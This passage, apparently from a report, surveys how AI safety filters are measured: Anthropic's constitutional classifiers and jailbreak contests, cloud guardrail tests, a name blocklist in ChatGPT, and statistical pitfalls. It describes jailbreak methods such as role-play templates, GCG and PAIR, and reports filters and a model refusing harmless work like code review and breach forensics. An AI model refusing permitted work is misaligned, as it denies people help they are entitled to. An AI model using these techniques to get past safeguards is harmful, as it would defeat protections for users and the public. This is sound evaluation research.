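Sharma and colleagues tested two versions, so the attack results for one can't be combined with the refusal rate for the other. The first was a prototype covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a field. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. None of their 113 reports described a method that got answers to all ten test questions in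 even half the detail an unprotected model gives. But the prototype also refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which made it impractical for a general chatbot.

Sharma and colleagues then took a random tenth of the attackers' prompts and ran them against different combinations of defences:

| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| Refusal-trained model | about 14% |
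| Refusal-trained model and prompt classifier | 2% |
| Refusal-trained model and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Refusal training prevented about one in eight of the harmful answers, and the classifiers prevented about 96% of the rest. Even the unprotected model had a low rate of harmful answers, probably because many attackers had changed the meaning of the questions while trying to get past the safeguards. They were also trying to get past both defences at once, so the share each defence prevented might differ with another set of prompts.

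The second version covered only chemical weapons and used smaller classifiers. The team tested it on automatically generated jailbreak prompts of kinds left out of the training data. Claude gave harmful answers to 86% of these prompts without the classifiers and 4.4% with them, according to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

Attacks on refusal training alone succeeded 14% of the time in the first test and 86% in the second. The two tests used different releases of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the prompts and the grading probably explain more of the difference. The second test used only prompts that had drawn a harmful answer from a model without safety training. An answer in that test also counted as harmful if it covered a quarter of the topics in an unprotected model's answer, while the first test required half of the unprotected model's score.

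Sharma and colleagues ran the second version on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations to measure its effect on ordinary users. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, an increase that Anthropic says was not statistically significant. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7%.

The team also tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, with three styles of instruction. With each, it let more attacks through, refused more traffic and cost more than the trained classifiers. In BELLS-O, by contrast, the best general models did about as well as the best guards on plain requests. Anthropic's classifiers may have done better because they were trained on a single narrow subject, although Anthropic also designed the test.

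When the team trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data, the larger ones caught more attacks at the same false-positive rate. Comparisons between companies' guards showed no clear effect of size, perhaps because those guards also differ in their training data.

### A week of public attacks

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a week. It counted 339 participants who got past at least the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, and estimated that they spent 3,700 hours trying. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal.

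Anthropic argues that the demo was easier to beat than a real service. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could learn only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a live service it could investigate users who repeatedly trigger them. The demo was harder in other ways, since real attackers have more than a week and no reason to report their successes.

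The grader was a Claude model, and it refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on one question. Anthropic estimates that rerunning the grader with corrections would have changed the result for only 0.26% of all submissions.

### The 2026 successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads the prompt and the answer together, because an answer can look harmless without the prompt. This required 50% more compute, so the team looked for a less compute-intensive way to screen most of the traffic first.

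Their solution was a linear probe. As Claude processes each token, it computes a long list of internal numbers. The probe multiplies each of these by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z_t = w · a_t + b

Here a_t is the list of internal numbers at token t, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. A higher z means the exchange is more likely to be harmful. The probe needs almost no extra computation because Claude has to compute a_t anyway.

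Each label used to train the probe covers a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly. The team therefore averages the probe's score z over 16 tokens at a time and weights each position in the training loss in proportion to e raised to that average. Positions with high scores dominate the loss, so the probe is barely penalised for scoring the innocent opening of a harmful exchange as harmless. It is heavily penalised for a confident mistake anywhere in a harmless exchange, which is appropriate because a single flag stops the answer.

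If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier and combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

In tests on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, combining the probe with a separate classifier worked better than combining two separate classifiers. The probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than the two classifiers' scores did with each other, so one could more often catch what the other missed.

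Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic throughout December 2025 as a shadow deployment, a trial alongside the live product. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The team compared four designs. In this table, a high-risk attack is one that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

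| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | High-risk attacks found | Attack prompts sent | Live traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

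Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to computation. The 0.05% that it gives as the refusal rate on harmless queries includes correct flags, so the false-positive rate is probably lower. The 87% drop it reports from the original system comes from comparing that 0.05% with the 0.38-point rise in refusals from the 2025 paper, which the earlier team measured differently and on different traffic. In the newer comparison, the older design flagged 0.073% of traffic, so the drop was about a third. The final system flagged slightly more traffic than the two designs before it.

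The team set the thresholds of the first two designs so that each flagged 0.1% of the ChatGPT conversations in WildChat, a large set of real conversations. On Claude's traffic, the designs flagged 0.073% and 0.038%. Testing on WildChat therefore overestimated how much both designs would flag on another service, and didn't reveal that one would flag about twice as much as the other.

The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker than it looks in the table, because the counts are small. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attack prompts would be expected to produce three or four high-risk attacks. Even if the attempts were independent, there would be one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The comparison is also weaker because the designs protected different versions of Claude. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Contest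 participants found none for the third design either, but experts working outside the contest did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Failure to find a universal jailbreak in a contest is therefore limited evidence that none exists.

Some attacks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues measured this for two attacks using GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions. Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. An attack success rate doesn't reflect this loss unless the grader checks whether the answers are correct.

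### Why the figures cover only a few severe harms

The rules for these classifiers concern weapons that could kill large numbers of people. The classifiers should therefore let through a request for help with fraud or harassment, leaving the model's refusals or another filter to stop it. A detection rate for chemical-weapons jailbreaks doesn't apply to jailbreaks in general.

The low refusal rates also depend on the narrow scope. Most people never ask Claude about anything like nerve agents, so most conversations are easy to let through. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to all four kinds of weapon, the false-positive rate on Claude.ai was about 1.74%, compared with the rise of 0.38 points for chemical weapons alone. The thresholds may also have differed, but a filter with broader rules has more borderline conversations to misclassify. A filter for all 11 of BELLS-O's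 categories would have many more.

Average rates also don't show which users get the most false positives. Sharma and colleagues report that the increase in false positives was more noticeable on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues' probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. Even at an average flag rate of 0.05%, a chemist could be interrupted often while most users almost never are.

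The focus on universal jailbreaks suits weapons better than most other harms. Sharma and colleagues reason that a non-expert would need reliable answers to many questions to build a weapon, so a defence can be useful even if it sometimes lets an answer through. Someone who wants a phishing email needs only one answer, and a filter with no known universal jailbreak could still often fail to block such requests.

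### Filters on three cloud platforms

Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* covers a wider range of harms. Unit 42 is the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, a security company that sells products to protect AI systems and advertises them in the report. The company would benefit if readers decided that the filters built into cloud platforms weren't enough.

The team finished testing three unnamed platforms before 10 March 2025. It used the same language model on all three, switched on every safety filter and chose the strictest settings. The 1,000 harmless prompts included general knowledge questions, maths problems, image descriptions, requests to review Python code, and prompts that used words such as "kill" innocently. The 123 harmful prompts came from JailbreakBench, and people had judged each one successful in earlier tests.

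| Platform | Harmless prompts blocked (of 1,000) | Jailbreak prompts blocked (of 123) | Harmful answers blocked with the prompt filter off (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (0.1%) | 65 (53%) | 9 |
| 2 | 6 (0.6%) | 112 (91%) | 13 |
| 3 | 131 (13.1%) | 114 (93%) | 8 |

Platform 3 blocked two more jailbreak prompts than Platform 2, but also 125 more harmless ones. The platforms' "strictest" settings evidently use very different thresholds. Platform 1's detection rate may be slightly too low, because Unit 42 also reports that Platform 1's filter missed 51 prompts, which leaves seven unaccounted for. If the filter blocked those seven, the rate would be 59%.

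Code review prompts caused false positives on all three platforms. They were the only harmless prompts that Platforms 1 and 2 blocked, and they made up 25 of the 131 that Platform 3 blocked. One blocked prompt contained an ordinary script for plotting data. Unit 42 suggests that the filters react to certain keywords or to the format of code, although it couldn't see how they work. Another 95 of Platform 3's errors were maths problems, so its overall false positive rate of 13.1% would change considerably with the mix of prompts. A company that runs a coding assistant would need to test the filters on its own users' code.

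Most of the missed jailbreak prompts used role-play. They rarely led to harm, because the model itself refused 109 of the 123 prompts. Refusal training stopped about as many of these prompts as the two better filters and many more than the third. This comparison covers only missed jailbreaks, because Unit 42 does not report how many harmless prompts the model refused. The jailbreaks were also public and old enough that developers could have trained against them, and Waibl and colleagues warn against testing filters on this collection at all.

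The output filters had few harmful answers to block because the model refused harmful prompts. In Unit 42's main results, the three platforms' output filters blocked two answers, one answer and none. Those counts probably come from runs in which the prompt filter had already removed most of the attacks. With the prompt filters off, the model gave 14 harmful answers, and the output filters missed five on Platform 1, one on Platform 2 and six on Platform 3. Unit 42 concludes that output filters often fail when the model doesn't refuse, which fits the results for Platforms 1 and 3 but not Platform 2.

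Platform 1 also allows a rough check on whether the filter and the model failed on the same prompts. Its prompt filter missed 51 prompts, and the model gave harmful answers to five of them. About six would be expected if the two failed independently. These results don't show the overlap seen with Llama-3-8B, though five cases are too few to rule it out.

### Names that ChatGPT would not write

In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT gave an error message and ended the chat whenever the name "David Mayer" came up. According to 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer*, the names of two law professors had the same effect anywhere in a prompt, even in the middle of a conversation.

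A report from the technology site Ars Technica, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, traces the errors to a hard-coded filter on the model's output. According to the report, such filters help OpenAI avoid embarrassment and legal trouble when the chatbot invents damaging claims about people. The filter worked like a keyword blocklist, although it wasn't a defence against jailbreaks. As one would expect of a blocklist, it couldn't distinguish a false accusation from a question about a professor's work, or one David Mayer from another. 404 Media found that the error appeared even when a prompt contained the name only in reverse. This fits a filter on output, because the answer would contain the name in its normal form.

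OpenAI soon fixed the problem for "David Mayer", but several other names still triggered the error, as The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported. There are no public error rates for this case, since only OpenAI could count the conversations that the filter cut off. The public learned of the problem because the error was obvious and anyone could reproduce it. An attacker whose prompt gets past a filter has no reason to report it, so public incidents will tend to overrepresent false positives.

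### Recent reports of filter errors

False positives can hinder security teams as they respond to an attack. *The story behind the intelligence*, a newsletter from Cisco's security research group, Talos, describes a breach in July 2026 at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The company's main cloud model refused to analyse forensic data from the attack, which delayed the response. Talos argues that safeguards increasingly block legitimate defensive work of this kind, but it doesn't give a rate, and Cisco sells security products. The error is still plausible as another case of the use–mention problem, because forensic data reproduce parts of the attack they document.

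Real attacks may also differ from test prompts. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026) examines prompt logs that real attackers left behind and indicates that most of their prompts were simpler than the attacks in benchmarks.

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as writing that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The quoted passage doesn't give a detection rate, a threshold or the kinds of misuse involved, so readers can't tell from it how far short the classifiers fell.

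Anthropic had published the final classifier design, with its 0.05% flag rate, only ten months earlier. The two statements could both be true. "Misuse classifiers" may cover hacking and other subjects outside the weapons rules, where harmless and harmful requests are harder to tell apart. The required standard can also rise while the classifier stays the same, because a prompt that gets past it draws more dangerous help from a more capable model. Johnson also reports that Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including SecureBio, "employee-like access" to its models, which could let them check some of the error rates that Anthropic doesn't publish.

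## Why rates measured on different datasets cannot be ranked

Meta's attack detector Prompt Guard flagged 0.6% of harmless prompts when Chang and colleagues tested it and about 31% when Waibl and colleagues did. The teams used different versions. Chang and colleagues tested the original detector from 2024, while the figure of 31% is for the larger of the two Prompt Guard 2 models. But each version's rate also varies widely with the harmless text in the test, as results from several studies show:

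| Harmless text | Version | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 generated prompts, mostly plain instructions (Chang and colleagues) | original | 0.6% |
| OR-Bench, requests that only look harmful (Wang and colleagues) | original | about 2% |
| Retrieved documents (*Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*) | original | 69.0% |
| Ordinary prompts in two injection datasets (Waibl and colleagues) | 2 | 0.2% and 0.3% |
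| Ordinary prompts in another injection test (Corll) | 2, smaller model | 5.1% |
| Requests in jailbreak form, the team's own set (Waibl and colleagues) | 2 | 12.9% |
| WildJailbreak (Waibl and colleagues) | 2 | 28.6% |
| BET, one sentence in 836 disguises (Waibl and colleagues) | 2 | about 52% |
| Agent tasks (ServiceNow) | 2 | 71% |

(The BET figure follows from the mean and the other two rates.)

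Waibl and colleagues' five rates range from 0.2% to about 52%, although they all come from the same version of one model. The choice of harmless prompts alone could therefore produce the whole gap between 0.6% and 31%.

Measured rates also depend on how many disguises each prompt uses. In BET, GPT-5.2 acting as a judge flagged 0.7% of harmless prompts with one disguise, 3.6% with two and 16.1% with three or more. Its detection rate on harmful prompts changed much less, from 92.1% to 97.0%.

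Detection rates for OpenAI's moderation service vary just as much:

| Harmful prompts | OpenAI model | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Main set (Zizzo and colleagues) | text-moderation-007 | 17.1% |
| New sources (Zizzo and colleagues) | text-moderation-007 | 7.4% |
| Attacks on three chat models (Chang and colleagues) | not stated | 33–40% |
| Plain harmful requests (Waibl and colleagues) | omni-moderation | 74.1% |

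The model version probably explains part of the difference. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran OpenAI's text moderation model and the newer omni-moderation on the same prompts. On cybersecurity, the text model caught 0.4% of the harmful prompts and omni-moderation caught 46.9%, but on code generation they caught only 0.0% and 0.1%.

A dataset's mix of attacks also affects the detection rate. In Chang and colleagues' test, OpenAI's service caught none of the encoded prompts and up to 64% of those from one automated attack. More encoded prompts would have lowered its average without any change to the service.

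A version name doesn't fully identify a hosted model. When Waibl and colleagues repeated their plain test after about six months, GPT-5.2's detection rate had fallen by 4.3 points. They couldn't find the reason, and they warn that a fixed model name doesn't guarantee that the provider still runs the model the same way.

### Different definitions of harm

Most test designers write their own list of harms, but Kang and colleagues started from more than 150 published policies, including company conduct rules, professional guidance for lawyers and the EU's data-protection law, GDPR. They used GPT-4o to extract more than 1,000 rules in eight fields. Language models with little or no safety training then wrote prompts that broke each rule, and the team had these rewritten as safe prompts on the same subject.

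Some of the 19 guards did well in one field and badly in another:

| Guard | Law: detection | Law: F1 | GDPR: detection | GDPR: F1 | Cybersecurity: detection | Cybersecurity: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 86.6% | 0.622 | 60.2% | 0.644 | 86.2% | 0.880 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 65.8% | 0.566 | 3.4% | 0.060 | 75.9% | 0.835 |
| WildGuard | 63.8% | 0.764 | 90.2% | 0.664 | 86.2% | 0.802 |
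| OpenAI omni-moderation | 4.8% | 0.089 | 10.5% | 0.169 | 46.9% | 0.591 |
| A filter that flags everything | 100% | 0.667 | 100% | 0.667 | 100% | 0.667 |

(The last row is a calculation that assumes equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts.)

Llama Guard 2 had the highest detection rate of all 19 guards in law, and WildGuard had the highest on GDPR. But each guard's F1 score in that field was slightly lower than a filter that flags every prompt would get. Both must have flagged a large share of the safe prompts too, so neither was much use there.

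Even two versions of the same guard can rank differently on different datasets. On GDPR, Llama Guard 4 caught far fewer harmful prompts than Llama Guard 2, but on social-media messages it caught more, 54.8% compared with 36.3%.

A miss in this test may be a correct decision under the guard's own policy. To compare guards with different policies fairly, a tester could test only the harms that all their policies cover. The tester could also give the same written policy to every guard that accepts one.

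### Settings and missing scores

A guard model's rank can depend heavily on its settings. In Waibl and colleagues' plain test of 24 systems, Qwen3Guard-8B ranked first in strict mode, with a detection rate of 94.9%. In loose mode, its rate would have been 82.3%, placing it 17th.

The usual remedy is to compare guards across all thresholds, or at one chosen false-positive rate, but this requires scores. Kang and colleagues avoided measures that need them because services such as Azure Content Safety and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail often return only a verdict or a coarse level. Guard models such as Llama Guard do assign a probability to the word "unsafe", but Kang and colleagues found no clear evidence that these probabilities are calibrated, which would mean that about 80% of the texts scored 0.8 are unsafe.

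Missing scores are a more serious problem than uncalibrated ones. Testers can compare guards at a fixed false-positive rate without calibrated probabilities, because they can set a separate threshold for each guard. But if a service returns only verdicts, as a blocklist does, they can only adjust the other guards to match its rate. Two such services with different rates can't be matched unless one has a setting that happens to bring the rates together.

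### Prompts the defence has already seen

A defence can do well on a test because its developers trained it on the same prompts or close variants of them, a problem researchers call contamination.

GuardrailAgent's results illustrate the problem. Chang and colleagues took two of the test's role-play templates from a collection of online jailbreaks that also supplied prompts for GuardrailAgent's store. GuardrailAgent caught every prompt based on either template. The store also contained prompts from PAIR, an automated attack that repeatedly rewrites its prompts, but GuardrailAgent caught only 70% to 77% of the PAIR prompts in the test. Storing examples of an attack method evidently helps less than storing the template itself.

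One way to check for contamination is to compare how often systems catch published prompts and new ones. The harmful prompts in Waibl and colleagues' plain test include 420 from existing datasets and 300 that the team wrote by hand. All 24 systems caught a larger share of the published prompts than of the new ones, with a median gap of about 11 percentage points.

| System | Published prompts | Hand-written prompts | Gap (points) |
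|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 98.6% | 84.8% | 13.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 98.0% | 88.9% | 9.1 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B (strict) | 97.9% | 91.0% | 6.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.5% | 81.8% | 11.7 |
| Ministral 3B | 92.3% | 89.7% | 2.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 80.6% | 52.0% | 28.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.0% | 56.7% | 22.3 |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 76.8% | 62.0% | 14.8 |

(PolyGuard-Qwen is a guard model, unrelated to Kang and colleagues' dataset.)

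PolyGuard-Qwen ranks first on the published prompts and ninth on the hand-written ones. Ministral 3B goes the other way, from 12th to second.

Contamination may not explain the whole gap. Published prompts could be more blatant, and the two groups differ slightly in subject. For example, the team wrote no prompts about harm to minors, which most systems detect easily, but such prompts make up only about 7% of the published group. The gap is therefore better evidence that published prompts overstate how well guards perform than that any particular guard was trained on them.

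The drop isn't always large. Hawkins and colleagues' BERT classifier still caught nearly all jailbreaks of types left out of its training data. But three of the five types belong to one family, in which the prompt claims the model has special powers or permissions, so withholding one of them left its close relatives in the training data. The result is encouraging for variations on known jailbreaks but weak evidence about new kinds.

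### Test prompts written by a related model

Language models now write many test prompts, which can favour other models from the same family. In Waibl and colleagues' first run, Ministral 3B scored about 97% and won by a wide margin. The team was suspicious because a modified Mistral model had written the synthetic prompts. They concluded that Ministral was detecting a "fingerprint", a statistical pattern in the writing of related models.

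To remove the pattern, they trained another model to turn Mistral's wording back into something closer to human writing:

1. They collected about 7,000 prompts written by people.
2. The Mistral model reworded each one in three styles.
3. They discarded rewordings that were nearly identical to the original or had drifted too far from its meaning.
4. They trained a model from a different family to recover the human version from the reworded one.

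They then ran all 380 synthetic harmful prompts through this model. Ministral 3B's detection rate fell from 97% to 94%, and no other system's rate changed materially. The synthetic prompts made up about a third of the 1,100 harmful ones, so the three-point overall fall means that Ministral's detection rate on the synthetic prompts fell by roughly nine points.

Models can also influence a test by selecting its prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose which synthetic prompts went forward for human approval, and it was also one of the systems tested. It caught 77.4% of the synthetic prompts and 57.8% of the other prompts. This 19.6-point gap was the largest of any system, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6's at 12.2 points. The median gap was 2.8 points. Waibl and colleagues can't rule out that Haiku tended to choose prompts that Claude models are better at catching.

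### Attacks aimed at one model

Chang and colleagues' results show how much a filter's score can depend on the model that an attack was optimised to beat. They applied one automated attack, GCG, to the same 160 harmful requests for two chat models:

| Filter | GCG prompts made for ChatGLM3-6B | GCG prompts made for Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 61.9% | 76.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 51.2% | 46.3% |
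| Prompt Guard | 18.1% | 60.0% |

(Prompt Guard checked only prompts. The other two rates include attacks caught by checking the answer.)

Prompt Guard caught 29 of the prompts made for ChatGLM3 and 96 of those made for Vicuna. It came last on one set and ahead of OpenAI's service on the other, although both sets used the same attack and requests. A reader who knew the attack but not the target model could draw the wrong conclusion about which filter was better.

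### Missing verdicts and unequal datasets

Testers also have to decide how to count prompts for which a system gives no usable verdict. On the plain test, gpt-oss-20b gave none for about 276 of 1,400 prompts, and its reported detection rate of 61.9% excludes those prompts. If all of those prompts were harmful, as seems likely, the rate would be about 46% with the missing verdicts counted as misses and about 71% with them counted as flags.

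The software that converts a guard model's replies into verdicts can have a similar effect. The detection rate of one guard model, ThinkGuard, rose by 9.0 points on prompts and 9.5 points on answers between Waibl and colleagues' two runs. They attribute the rise mainly to changes in how their software parsed the model's replies.

Averages add another choice. Waibl and colleagues' false-positive rates on jailbreak-style prompts give three datasets equal weight, although one has 899 harmless prompts and another has 210. Pooling the prompts reverses the order of two models:

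| Harmless prompts | Number | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's own set | 899 | 7.8% | 16.9% |
| BET | 836 | 7.5% | about 19% |
| WildJailbreak | 210 | 32.4% | 7.4% |
| **Average, datasets equal** | | **15.9%** | **14.4%** |
| **All prompts pooled** | 1,945 | **10.3%** | **about 17%** |

(The pooled rates are calculations from the separate results. Claude's exclude prompts without a verdict.)

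Neither average is right for every operator. The best weights for an operator would match the harmless prompts its users send, and a reader can apply such weights only if the report gives each dataset's result separately.

### How rare harmful prompts are

Suppose a filter catches 95% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, depends on how common harmful prompts are. With a million prompts:

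| | One harmful prompt in 1,000 | Half the prompts harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 1,000 | 500,000 |
| Harmful prompts flagged | 950 | 475,000 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 9,990 | 5,000 |
| **Precision** | **8.7%** | **99.0%** |

If π is the share of harmful prompts (the prevalence), d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then:

precision = π·d ÷ ( π·d + (1 − π)·f )

If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, this filter would need a false-positive rate of about 0.095%, rather than the assumed 1%, for half of its flags to be correct.

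The same effect appears in Zizzo and colleagues' results. OpenAI's service had a precision of 97.2% on the main set, where 16% of the prompts were harmful, and 65.1% on the new-source set, where 3.5% were. With 16% harmful prompts and the same detection and false-positive rates, precision on the new-source set would have been about 91%, so most of the fall came from the smaller share of harmful prompts.

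### What a comparable report must state

A report whose rates could be compared with others would give the exact prompts, the policy behind the labels, the version of each system and the test dates. It would also name the model that any model-specific attacks were built against, explain how the tester handled missing verdicts, and disclose any known overlap with training data.

For guards with adjustable scores, the tester would use one group of harmless prompts to set each threshold for the same target false-positive rate, such as 1%, then report detection and false-positive rates on a separate group of prompts. For systems with fixed verdicts, the tester would report both rates at the stated setting. The tester would also report results for each dataset alongside any average.

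The report also needs confidence intervals, and confirming a low false-positive rate takes a lot of data. Even if a filter flags no harmless prompts, the tester needs to try about 3,000 of them to be reasonably confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. Waibl and colleagues' plain test had only 300 harmless prompts, so Qwen3Guard's true rate could be as high as 1.3%. At that rate, if one prompt in 1,000 were harmful, only about 7% of its flags would be correct.

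A dataset's prompt count can also overstate how precisely it measures a detection rate. BET's 8,233 harmful prompts come from only ten requests, and Waibl and colleagues estimate that this repetition makes them about as informative as 155 unrelated prompts. GPT-5.2's 94.8% detection rate on BET therefore has a 95% interval of 90.1% to 99.6%.

When two guards have judged the same prompts, the cases where they disagree are more informative than their separate intervals. On the plain harmful prompts, Qwen3Guard's detection rate was 1.8 points above Granite Guardian's, and their intervals overlap. But Qwen3Guard caught 29 prompts that Granite Guardian missed, and missed nine that Granite Guardian caught. A split that uneven is unlikely to be due to chance. Readers can make the same comparison for other pairs of guards if the tester publishes every verdict.

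A tester can put refusal training and filters on the same scale by sending the same prompts through each complete system and checking what the user receives. The tester counts how many harmful prompts get harmful help and how many harmless requests get no useful answer. A vague reply then counts as a success for the defence if the prompt was a jailbreak and as a failure if the request was harmless.

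Here is an invented example with 100 harmful and 900 harmless prompts:

| System | Harmful answers | Harmless requests turned away | Extra harmless requests lost per harmful answer prevented | The same, with one harmful prompt in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without refusal training | 90 | 0 | | |
| Refusal-trained model | 30 | 24 | 0.4 | 44 |
| Refusal-trained model and blocklist | 27 | 33 | 3.0 | 333 |
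| Refusal-trained model and guard model | 8 | 63 | 1.8 | 197 |

The second row compares the model with and without refusal training, and the last two compare each filter with the refusal-trained model. The blocklist rejects fewer harmless requests in total than the guard model, but more for each harmful answer it prevents. The last column applies the same error rates to traffic in which harmful prompts are much rarer.

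Outside testers can rarely get a commercial model without its refusal training, so they may have to use the refusal-trained model as their baseline. They can still compare filters placed in front of it, or use the same two counts to compare different models. Each filter's result applies only to the model it was tested with, since Llama Guard's results differed greatly between Vicuna and Llama-3-8B.
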